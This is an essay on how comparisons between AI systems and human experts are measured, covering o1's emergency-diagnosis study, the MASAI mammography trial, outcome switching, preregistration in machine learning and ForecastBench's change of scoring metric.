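At triage, o1 succeeded on nine more patients than the better doctor. On a paired test, that lead is significant only if o1 and the doctor had different results on fewer than about 20 patients. The preprint specifies no primary outcome for this experiment, so any of the three stages could have been presented as the main result. Most reports used the triage result, which had the widest gap.

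allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as a letter on the *Science* website, argues that the model's edge fades as information accumulates and that the two sides were "equivalent" at admission. (The critique also describes 67% as the share of patients for whom o1 put the right diagnosis first. It is the share for whom the diagnosis was anywhere on the list.)

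Between triage and admission, o1's lead over Doctor 1 shrank from nine patients to two. That doesn't establish equivalence, and o1 still led Doctor 2 by nine. Whether the lead over Doctor 2 shrank depends on the metric. It fell from 17 percentage points to 12 when measured by successful lists, but grew when measured by failures, since o1 had 34% fewer than Doctor 2 at triage and 39% fewer at admission.

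The scores could also be expected to converge because the records contained more of other people's conclusions at each successive stage. By the time of admission, they included the hospital team's assessment and plan. A doctor or a model could score well by repeating these, much as a forecaster on ForecastBench can score well by copying the market price. The admission scores are therefore a poor measure of how well doctors or models reason with full information.

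The preprint also reports that the blinding worked, because one grader correctly identified whether a list came from a human or an AI only 14.8% of the time and the other only 2.7%. These figures seem to count "can't tell" as a wrong guess. The first grader answered "can't tell" for 83.5% of lists, but was right about nine times in ten when they did guess. The second grader's guesses were right less than one time in five. Any bias would affect only the minority of lists that the first grader recognised, but the 14.8% figure overstates how well the blinding worked.

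In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Raj Manrai, one of the study's senior authors, says the model "outperformed our very large physician baseline". Hundreds of doctors took part in the earlier studies that supplied the comparisons for the written cases, but the emergency result compares the model with two doctors.

### Points for every item

The 89% to 34% gap in the management experiment was the largest and, according to allenlimd, the most quoted. allenlimd objects that the scoring rubric rewards long lists. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, has 22 items worth a total of 19 points. A CT scan earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. The rubric deducts no points for unnecessary tests.

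In the randomized trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked on the same five cases. The paper says that wrong answers lost no marks under its rubric and defends this as normal practice in clinical exams. It adds that a cap on the points for each question was meant to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. In the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) conceded that doctors with GPT-4 might have scored higher "merely through verbosity alone". They also warned that a higher score means a more comprehensive answer and that no cut-off marks good care.

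The 2025 trial offers one way to test the objection. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the lead of doctors with GPT-4 over doctors without it from 6.5 points to 3.7, which was still significant. At the same rate, o1-preview would have needed to write about 18,000 more characters per case than the doctors, or roughly 3,000 words, for length to explain its whole 55-point lead. That is a long extrapolation, but GPT-4's score also suggests that length doesn't explain the whole lead, since GPT-4 tends to write at length too and scored only 42% on these cases.

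Penalizing unnecessary items is a harsher test. If the scores on the weight-loss question matched the overall ones, the model would have about 17 of the 19 points and a doctor about 6.5. If each unnecessary item lost a point, the doctor would draw level when the model listed ten or eleven more of them than the doctor did, or 21 more if each lost half a point. A difference of ten is quite possible. In another of the experiments, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan helpful.

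Adjusting for length would probably change only the margin, but a full-point penalty for an extra test could change the winner. The right penalty depends on how much the test burdens the patient, so an extra biopsy should lose far more points than an extra blood test.

allenlimd also argues that the results as a whole fit the objection, since the model's lead was large where the scoring rewarded lists and small elsewhere. The probability estimates contradict this. They gave no credit for listing anything, yet the model was much more accurate than clinicians on most of them. After a positive test for breast cancer, the true probability was between 3% and 9%. The median clinician said 50% and the median model answer was 2.8%. (Both did terribly on urinary infection, where the reference range after a positive test was 0% to 8.3%. The clinicians' median was 80% and the model's was 90%.)

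Another problem with the 55-point gap is that different people graded the two sides. The doctors' answers came from the earlier trial and were marked by its graders, while two other physicians marked o1-preview's five answers, one for each case. (Both sides answered the same cases, although allenlimd's summary says otherwise.) If the new graders were more generous, that accounts for part of the gap. One panel could address both problems with little extra work by grading all the old and new answers, mixed together, with and without a penalty.

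### Diagnoses that must not be missed

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objects to the metric in the emergency experiment. Panthagani argues that an emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them, and that guessing the final diagnosis comes later. An emergency doctor who can list only five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain will include a heart attack even if heartburn is more likely. The list may then fail the study's test even though it does what the doctor intended.

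A made-up breakdown of the triage scores shows how the winner could change. Suppose 12 of the 76 patients had a deadly condition:

| | Deadly conditions listed | Other diagnoses listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10 of 12 | 41 of 64 | 51 of 76 |
| Doctor | 12 of 12 | 30 of 64 | 42 of 76 |

The model has higher overall accuracy, with nine more patients right than the doctor, but it misses two deadly conditions and the doctor misses none. Most people would prefer to have the doctor at triage.

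In the experiment with 20 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues also counted, as a secondary outcome, how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, as classed by a previous study, the model listed from the information available at triage. The model listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly higher than the median for attendings, residents or GPT-4. Only 18 cases had such diagnoses, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the model is as safe as doctors. If the true miss rates were 5% and 10%, a study would need about 435 deadly cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

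On this metric, the model's clear lead disappears, but there is no evidence that doctors would do better. Rescoring the 76 emergency patients wouldn't settle which is better. The doctors in the study were internal medicine specialists asked to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, so they had less reason than emergency doctors might have had to fill their lists with deadly conditions. The study also included only admitted patients, so a model that treated every patient as an emergency would look safe, and the study would miss the harm to people who should have gone home.

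The research team largely agrees with Panthagani about the metric's limits. The preprint already noted that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, "and not diagnostic accuracy". In Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, another senior author, describes the result as evidence that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real records, not just on tidy written cases. He adds that deploying them may not improve care. That is a fair reading. The stronger claim came partly from the press release, which stated that the AI "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called that sentence too optimistic in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of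 a large language model*.

In the same collection of comments, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted a different gap in the study, which reports an average over all patients but not which ones the model got wrong. The average would not show whether the errors were concentrated among older patients or people who speak little English.

### Reviews of the field

Confident claims from thin evidence were common in medical AI well before language models. In 2020, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed studies that compared deep-learning systems with clinicians on medical images. They found records of only ten randomised trials, two published and eight under way. Of the 81 non-randomised studies, nine were prospective, meaning they recruited new patients, and the median study compared the AI with four experts. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts said the AI was at least comparable to clinicians, and only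 31 said further prospective studies or trials were needed. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias.

The 61 claims were stronger than the study designs could support, though not necessarily false. A study with four readers can seldom establish that an AI is as good as clinicians in general. Many such studies also averaged the readers' sensitivity and specificity, which makes doctors look worse than they are.

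A 2025 review by Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of how accurately generative AI diagnoses patients. Averaged over all models, the AI was right about 52% of the time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of physicians overall or of non-specialists, but it was about 16 percentage points lower than that of expert physicians. The same data therefore support both "no significant difference from doctors" and "worse than experts", depending on which doctors are the comparison group. The average also included many weak and old models, so it is a poor guide to the best current ones. The reviewers rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias.

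### MASAI and the cancers that screening missed

The primary outcome of the Swedish MASAI trial was set in advance and did not change as more striking results came in. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest risk. The trial therefore compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it.

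The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. Researchers have to wait about two years to count them. The number of cancers found at screening is available at once but is a less reliable measure of benefit, because some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm.

Early results in 2023 showed that the AI arm had found about 20% more cancers, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Had the trial not already committed to a different measure, it could have presented either figure as its main result. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

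Missed cancers were an estimated 12% lower with AI support, but the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish any reduction. The trial tested whether AI support was non-inferior, with a margin of 20%. The interval's upper limit was 1.18, narrowly below the required 1.20. With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed. One can argue that 20% is too generous, but the researchers set it before they could know the result.

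## Preregistration and other safeguards in AI evaluation

The MASAI team could hold back its more striking early results because it had committed to a primary outcome before it had any results. Preregistration puts such a commitment in a dated record that outsiders can check. Readers can then distinguish planned tests, whose P values have their usual meaning, from patterns that researchers found by looking through the data.

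A preregistered metric can still be a bad one. A team could register a rubric that never deducts marks for unnecessary medical tests, follow its plan exactly, and learn little about whether the AI or the doctors would treat patients better. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023) give the same warning about metrics that are poor proxies for success in real use.

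### Outcomes switched despite registration

Laws in the US and many other places require researchers to register clinical trials and name their outcomes in advance. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked in *COMPare* whether published articles reported the outcomes named in advance. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the earlier protocol or registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

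Even under that lenient rule, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without flagging them as new.

The 87% figure is the easiest of these to quote but the least informative, because it counts any trial with a discrepancy, even one missing secondary outcome out of a dozen. Goldacre and colleagues did not include it among the four primary outcomes they set for their own project. The choice of figure also changes which journal looks worst. Articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals, but 20 of the journal's 22 trials had some discrepancy, the second-highest share.

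The team sent the journals 58 correction letters. The journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Registration made the switching visible, but finding it still took between one and seven hours per trial, and editors could ignore the findings. AI companies announce many results on their own websites, where there is no editor to ask for a correction.

### Preregistration in machine learning

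Machine learning has its own safeguard, the held-out test set, which researchers are supposed to use only once, after they have finished building a model. Hofman and colleagues argue that this leaves too many choices open. They cite a study that predicted how often people would share a social media post. Its model was almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten shares, largely because very few posts do, but it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A researcher who tried both measures could publish the first result as a success and drop the second.

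One proposed remedy is a two-part preregistration form. Before training a model, researchers write down the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. Before testing it, they record the final model and its settings, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already seen the test data. When six PhD students tried the form, three described plans for going back to the test data if the score disappointed them, even though they had just been told the form's purpose. A sample of six students from one university can't show how common such plans are.

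NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues describe a stricter format in which reviewers judge a paper before the experiments are run. Other fields call this a registered report, and its main attraction is that reviewers can't reject a study for a dull result. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) lists 23 papers. Judging by their titles, none compares AI with people.

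Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, searched the main archive of language technology research and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a plan of their own. They drafted lists of questions for different kinds of study. Before analysing a system's errors, for instance, researchers would state which errors they expect, how they will sample the outputs, and how many judges will assess them. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied that preregistration has drawbacks, and that the field should require it only where a false positive could do serious harm.

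### Preregistered comparisons of AI and people

Some recent comparisons have registered plans. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 researchers and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers, such as the field or the number of authors, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance.

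| Task | Average individual (AI, human) | Pooled predictions (AI, human) |
|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416, 0.411 (P = 0.82) | 0.475, 0.584 (P = 0.023) |
| Gender, single features | 0.624, 0.578 (P = 0.026) | 0.693, 0.731 (P = 0.21) |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.400, 0.128 (P < 0.001) | 0.528, 0.348 (P = 0.17) |

On pairs of features for gender, individual people and models both scored close to chance.

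The title's claim of "complementary strengths" rests partly on the table's right-hand column, where pooled humans beat pooled AI on one task. The registered plan did not include pooling. Li and colleagues also replaced their three registered accuracy measures with a single new one. They disclose both changes, but not whether they had seen results when they made the second. After a Bonferroni correction for the table's six tests, only the AI's lead on pairs of features for race remains significant. The data are public, so anyone can calculate the registered measures and see whether the winners change.

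Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a research idea from either an expert or an AI. Blind reviewers then scored the projects. The registered hypothesis was that the two groups of ideas would score differently after execution. Human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five measures when each of the 181 reviews was treated as a separate data point, but no difference was significant when each of the 43 ideas was treated as one. The second analysis is better because reviews of the same project aren't independent, and Si and colleagues accept that they could not confirm their hypothesis.

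Their title and abstract lead with a different measure, the drop in each idea's score between the proposal and the finished project. AI ideas dropped significantly more. But the difference between the two drops equals the AI's lead before execution plus the humans' lead after it. For novelty, that is

0.87 + 0.17 = 1.04 points,

so most of the gap comes from the AI's head start. On all four measures, more than half of it does. The result is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's proposals relative to the human ones, and much weaker evidence that the human ideas turned out better.

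*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) registered its writing experiment and several measures of diversity, but picked one of them as primary only after registration, to match earlier work. The language model simulations were not registered, and the paper labels them exploratory. The title's claim about what models cannot simulate comes from those simulations.

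In all three studies, the registered plan allowed a headline claim that it did not specify. Readers can see this only because the researchers registered a plan and listed their departures from it. Any figure for the share of human–AI comparisons that do this would be a guess, but Hofman and colleagues described the practice as still uncommon in predictive modelling in 2023.

### A specimen plan

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the prompts, the model version and its settings, the analysis, and the limits of the claim. A comparison with people needs the same detail for the human side. Here is a plan for an imaginary study of diagnosis in emergency rooms:

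| Line | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | At triage, does the model list emergency patients' final diagnoses more or less often than emergency doctors do? |
| Items | The first 1,300 eligible adults who arrive at three named hospitals after registration, including those later sent home |
| Exclusions | Patients without a settled diagnosis after 30 days; a clerk who has seen neither side's answers applies this rule |
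| Headline metric | Share of patients whose final diagnosis is on a list of up to five |
| Human benchmark | 40 fully trained emergency doctors from other hospitals, with ten minutes per patient |
| Pooling | One randomly assigned doctor per patient and no discussion; the human score is the share of patients they get right |
| Model and effort | One named version at its highest reasoning setting, with the attached prompt; neither side may look anything up |
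| Attempts | One per patient for each side; one rerun after a technical fault; a blank or a refusal counts as a miss |
| Post-processing | A script puts both sides' lists into the same format and keeps the first five entries |
| Grading | Two doctors who don't know which side wrote a list, and a third if they disagree |
| Equivalence margin | 5 percentage points |
| Winner | The side that leads, if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero; "equivalent" if the 90% interval lies within the margin; both labels if both apply; otherwise "unresolved" |
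| Secondary results | Deadly conditions listed, and cost per patient |
| New model | The named model keeps the headline; a newer one may answer the same cases as a secondary result, and needs new patients for a headline of its own |
| Earlier knowledge | Every model, prompt and metric the team has already tried, with the results |

The sample size comes from two sources of noise. Suppose the model and the doctor get different results on 30% of patients, and the doctors' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the gap is then roughly

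√(0.30/1,300 + 0.05²/40) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points. That gives about an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the two sides are equally good. A margin of 2 points would be out of reach with 40 doctors, however many patients the team added, because the differences between doctors alone would leave too much uncertainty. Asking the model about each patient ten times wouldn't help much either, since it adds answers but no patients or doctors.

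A preregistration should state how blank answers will be scored, because that choice can affect the result. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, excluded empty outputs, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's as harmful. GPT-5.2's result is no longer significant under the registered rules (P = 0.08), which also averaged the scores differently. The paper includes a table comparing the registered test with the one the researchers ran, a good format for other studies to copy.

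Graders also need a rule for when they disagree too much. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), the researchers planned to revise the rubric and regrade everything if Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), fell below 0.60. Kappa was 0.23, but they reported the original grades without regrading. They also completed only 960 of 1,440 planned runs and registered the wrong draft of their plan. They disclosed all of this, so readers can discount the result.

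A plan can allow for foreseeable changes and still limit the researchers' choices. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) fixed its prompts, scoring and hardware. It permitted one change of hardware before the first run of its replication and required the researchers to stop if anything changed later. The emergency-room plan could likewise permit one named substitute model in case the company withdraws the original before the first patient arrives.

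### Other safeguards

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, three of which cover human baselines. Evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited; their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the AI's; and the time, resources and incentives they had. These details would have shortened several of the disputes over human benchmarks. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* grades only the reporting, so a team could choose its human benchmark after seeing the scores and still earn full marks for describing it. Under another criterion, evaluators should state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered that in advance. As worded, the criterion appears to give full credit on the second point to a team that truthfully says it did not.

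Testing on questions whose answers don't exist yet prevents contamination and leaks, and nobody can choose a metric by its result until the outcomes are known. After that, they can, unless the organisers have already fixed the metric, as Metaculus does for its main comparison. The approach suits forecasting and can extend to medicine, since the patients in the specimen plan haven't arrived when the team registers it. It suits mathematics or law less well, and the answers can take years.

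Sealed test sets, where an organiser keeps the questions or answers secret, are faster. They make it hard to tailor an AI to the questions if the organiser limits how often each company can submit. But they don't constrain how human performance is measured, so ARC Prize, for instance, could still change its human baseline after launch.

Using independent scorers can remove the temptation to mark one side generously, but the scorers have their own preferences. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* dropped AI scorers because they ranked the work inconsistently and favoured AI-written text. Human judges can have similar trouble even when they don't know the source of an answer, because its length and polish are still visible. In the study by Li and colleagues, blind raters preferred the AI's theories, which were more elaborate, but more elaborate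 theories did not predict the data more accurately.

Reporting every metric is the easiest safeguard, and a multiverse analysis extends it to other choices by reporting the results under each reasonable combination of them. Readers can then find the result that suits their own purpose. A press office can still choose the most flattering one, so full reporting works best when the team has also named a headline metric in advance.

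The remaining option is adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed. People who disagree design a test together and write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. Before the next round of ForecastBench, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment could agree on who counts as a superforecaster, whether the superforecasters may confer, how often they may update, and how small a gap counts as parity. It would then be hard for Good Judgment to raise those points after losing, or for the institute to declare parity without a margin.

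If the two sides can't agree on a metric, each can name one, and a side wins only if it is significantly ahead on both. With two-sided 5% tests, if AI and the experts perform equally well, this rule produces a false AI win at most 2.5% of the time, however the metrics correlate. The method is slow and leaves more results unresolved, and opponents can overlook the same problem. Even so, it addresses a weakness of ordinary registration, where a critic who had no say in the plan can always propose a better metric afterwards.

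### Objections to registration

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want to measure how much AI increases people's ability to do harm. They note that large human studies take months, while models advance from week to week. They suggest predicting a new model's effect from its benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. The prediction would matter most for a model unlike any before it, but it would also be least reliable for such a model.

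The problem is smaller when the AI and the people work separately. The team can collect the human answers first, keep them sealed, and run the newest model last, as long as the plan states how to choose it (for example, the highest-ranked model on a named index on a named date). Vaccaro and colleagues still want registration, and suggest that national AI safety institutes keep dangerous plans in a restricted archive. They also want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm. The specimen study would need about 2,300 patients, with the same 40 doctors, to have a 95% chance of confirming equivalence.

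Labs rerun benchmarks for years, so one standing plan can cover every run. It would fix the metric, the settings and the number of attempts, and set a date for testing new people. The main metric of TASTE had been public for three months when Sarah Wang tested newer models on it, so nobody could have chosen it to suit those models' scores. A standing plan can't control which of dozens of benchmarks a company puts in its launch announcement, but the company could publish its list before it has any scores.

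A more awkward objection to preregistration is that a lab can experiment privately and then register whatever worked. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates looking at all ten of his patients, registering only the hypothesis that fits, and then "testing" it on the same ten. Van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that no registry can stop someone from doing this. Testing on new items largely prevents it, because a pilot result that was luck will probably vanish on patients who had not arrived when the lab registered. But if the pilot showed that the AI really is better on one metric out of five, the lead will survive, and registration won't reveal that the lab passed over the other four. The specimen plan therefore has a line for what the lab already knew. Unless an outsider can inspect the lab's logs, that line depends on the lab's honesty.

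The last objection is that registration penalises discovery. Gelman and Loken, whose work on forking paths is a standard argument for registration, wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Søgaard and colleagues add that if registered work earns more trust, supervisors will steer students towards safe predictions. They also argue that people who have publicly predicted a result will work harder to find it. This concern applies less to a plan like the specimen, which predicts no winner.

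Researchers who register a plan can still run exploratory analyses, but they have to label the results as exploratory, which makes a finding less impressive until someone repeats it. The best-known result of the GPT-4 trial was exploratory, and it prompted another trial. Søgaard and colleagues would accept the drawback of labeling for legal and medical systems but avoid it elsewhere. By that standard, researchers would need to register a test of whether AI diagnoses patients better than doctors, but not an informal contest between two chatbots.

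## When is it right to change the metric after the results?

A registered plan fixes the metric before the results arrive, but sometimes the results show that the metric was bad. If researchers keep it, they publish a score they know to be misleading, but replacing it means choosing a metric after seeing the results, which registration is meant to prevent.

### The argument in four steps

The case against post hoc metrics runs as follows:

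1. The choice of metric depended on the results.
2. The researchers neither disclosed this nor corrected for it.
3. The error rate they stated is therefore wrong.
4. So their claim is weaker than it looks.

The first step fails for the committee that changed its heart trial's main outcome halfway through, because it had seen only masked data.

Disclosing a change of metric doesn't correct the P value. Suppose a team reports that it switched from accuracy to F1 after seeing both scores. Readers now know that the P value for F1 lacks its usual meaning, but to correct it they need to know how many metrics the team looked at. The statement "We explored several metrics" discloses the problem but leaves out that number.

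The third step holds only if the change could have altered the verdict, which turning fractions into percentages could not do. The step also assumes that the claim came with an error rate, and many leaderboards don't publish one.

The fourth step gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. When a P value is picked as the best of ten, a Bonferroni correction multiplies it by ten, so 0.00001 becomes 0.0001 and 0.03 becomes 0.30. Both claims are weaker than they look, but the first is still very strong.

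### Replacing a broken metric

Researchers should replace a metric that turns out to be broken, whichever side benefits. Suppose a scoring script rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The answer is correct whether the AI or a human expert gave it, and whatever led the team to check the script. But the results may have influenced whether anyone checked, so the team should look for mistakes that favor either side, ideally by having someone re-mark every answer without knowing who gave it.

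Most complaints about metrics leave more room for choice. A team that decides exact matching is too strict can switch to F1, human graders or an AI judge, and each might produce a different winner. The old metric's fault is a good reason to drop it, but doesn't show which metric should replace it. The team should therefore publish the scores under both the old and new metrics, and treat the new verdict as provisional until the AI and the human experts have answered new questions.

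### ForecastBench's new index

The Forecasting Research Institute changed ForecastBench's main metric in March 2026, while superforecasters were still ahead. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that the Brier score is in squared units of probability, so few readers can tell whether 0.086 is good. They replaced it with

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

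The scale runs from 0%, for a forecaster who is always certain of the wrong answer, to 100%, for one who is always certain of the right one. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't favors the right answer every time but has an index of 51%.

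The institute announced that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. With a single question, the index is 100% minus the gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best on average by saying 100%. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the best forecast to give is close to the honest one.

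The change did not affect the ranking, but it moved the estimated date when AI would match superforecasters. The institute had been estimating that date by drawing a straight line through the best AI scores. The line reached parity in March 2027 under the Brier score and in May 2027 under the index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues published both dates and said they had no strong evidence for preferring either line. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, earlier than both dates but inside both 95% intervals.

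A stranger thing happened to market questions, on which the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the way ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On the same questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. To that difference ForecastBench adds *C*, the market's average Brier score on all resolved market questions, and it converts the sum to the index:

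| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The questions that resolved between April and August were harder for the market, so *C* rose by 37% and the superforecasters' index fell. They would have lost first place even without this rise, because Cassi's difference from the market was −0.0220, and with April's *C* it would have led them by 81.5 to 80.3.

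Changing *C* can't reorder the results within one column, because ForecastBench adds the same *C* for everyone and the square root keeps larger numbers larger, but it does affect how much larger one error is than another. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's error on market questions at about 50% above the superforecasters'. With August's *C*, the gap for the same forecasts would be about 33%.

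The order can change when someone averages two columns. Take two imaginary forecasters:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Brier score | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Y, Brier score | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| X, index | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Y, index | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Y has the better average Brier score, but X has the better average index. The square root stretches differences near zero, so X gains more from its excellent market score than it loses from its poor dataset score. A large enough rise in *C* would put Y ahead again, even if neither changed its forecasts. Kučinskas and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the Brier scores before taking the square root. A reader who averages the two published index columns is averaging after the square root, and may get a different winner.

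This post hoc change is about as harmless as such a change can be, because the reason for it had nothing to do with who was ahead and the institute left the old scores available.

### Consistency and the size of errors

Replacing accuracy with a measure of something else is a bigger step than rescaling it. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue that average accuracy hides how much an AI's work varies and how bad its mistakes are. They went back to a 2016 contest for statisticians. Each entry was a single script that had to analyse 7,700 datasets its writers couldn't see and estimate the effect of a treatment that wasn't randomly assigned. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

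Perrett and colleagues gave the contest's instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 twenty times:

| Outcome | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Comparable to middling entries in the contest | 8 |
| Ran, but did notably worse than the experts | 4 |
| Typical error between 3 and 219 billion standard deviations | 5 |
| Failed to run | 3 |

(Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.)

The contest had already fixed four measures: the typical size of the errors, the bias, how often the 95% intervals contained the truth, and the width of those intervals. Nobody chose these to make Codex look bad, so the first step of the argument is wrong for them. The variation between scripts is a newer measure, and the paper's main text mentions no registered plan. Perrett and colleagues call the comparison with experts "a secondary outcome", yet the first finding in their abstract is that experts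 did better on average.

The human benchmark is partly post hoc. Perrett and colleagues count the nine original expert entries and nine more that the organisers built after the contest by combining features of the best methods. The organisers built these knowing what had worked, information that Codex lacked. But the team also picked Codex after it beat GPT-5.2 Pro in a pilot, which helped the AI.

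The comparison of consistency is the weakest part. The standard deviation of the typical error was 0.029 across human entries and 58 billion across Codex's. But the human figure measures variation among finished entries from different people, while Codex's measures variation among repeated attempts by one model, and no statistician submitted twenty attempts at the same task. Two scripts account for nearly all of the 58 billion, although the figure without them is still 709. A user who looked at the output would throw away an estimate that was off by a billion standard deviations. Perrett and colleagues reply that people often don't check, and cite an outage at Amazon's cloud service caused by AI-written code.

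The experts still win however you summarise the scripts. They lead on the average, the median Codex script is one of the four that did notably worse, and even the best Codex script fell short of the best human entries. How often Codex fails badly is much less certain. Five of its twenty attempts did, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

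Whether consistency is a fair standard depends on the claim. It would be an extra demand if OpenAI had claimed only that the model's average work matches an expert's. But OpenAI had called ChatGPT "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", and an expert whose analyses were absurd a quarter of the time would not keep the job. The size of errors was therefore relevant from the start. Perrett and colleagues measured it for both the model and the experts, while GDPval's severity ratings did not cover both.

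### Twenty-five Fields medalists

In September 2026, mathematicians proposed a new standard but gave no metric for it. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems.

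The medalists openly say that the results prompted their statement. The rest of the four-step argument mostly doesn't apply to them, because they state no error rate and don't claim that AI lost. They object that companies are pursuing a goal that mathematicians value mainly for what it used to bring. For generations, they write, nobody solved a famous problem without new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. If an AI can produce the solution without that process, the solution no longer shows that anyone understands more.

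This is an argument about construct validity, and its logic is sound. A test can be a good proxy for broader skill in people but not in machines. Because of how people learn law, a graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client, but a program that passes may not be able to.

Some mathematicians clearly cared about understanding before AI threatened to outperform them. In a famous 1994 essay, William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, rejected the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asked how they advance human understanding (recounted in Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). An essay in Boston Review adds that the word "understand" appeared in nine out of ten grant proposals from its author's department in one year, although applicants choose their words to please funders.

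The rewards in mathematics suggest a different standard. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes an obsession with being first to prove a theorem, and calls Thurston a "spectacular dissenter" from a public code of proving theorems and keeping quiet. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, was not one of the 25 signatories. He loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Collas, who sides with understanding, concedes that the economics of mathematics was based on mistaking theorems for the field's real product long before anyone trained a model.

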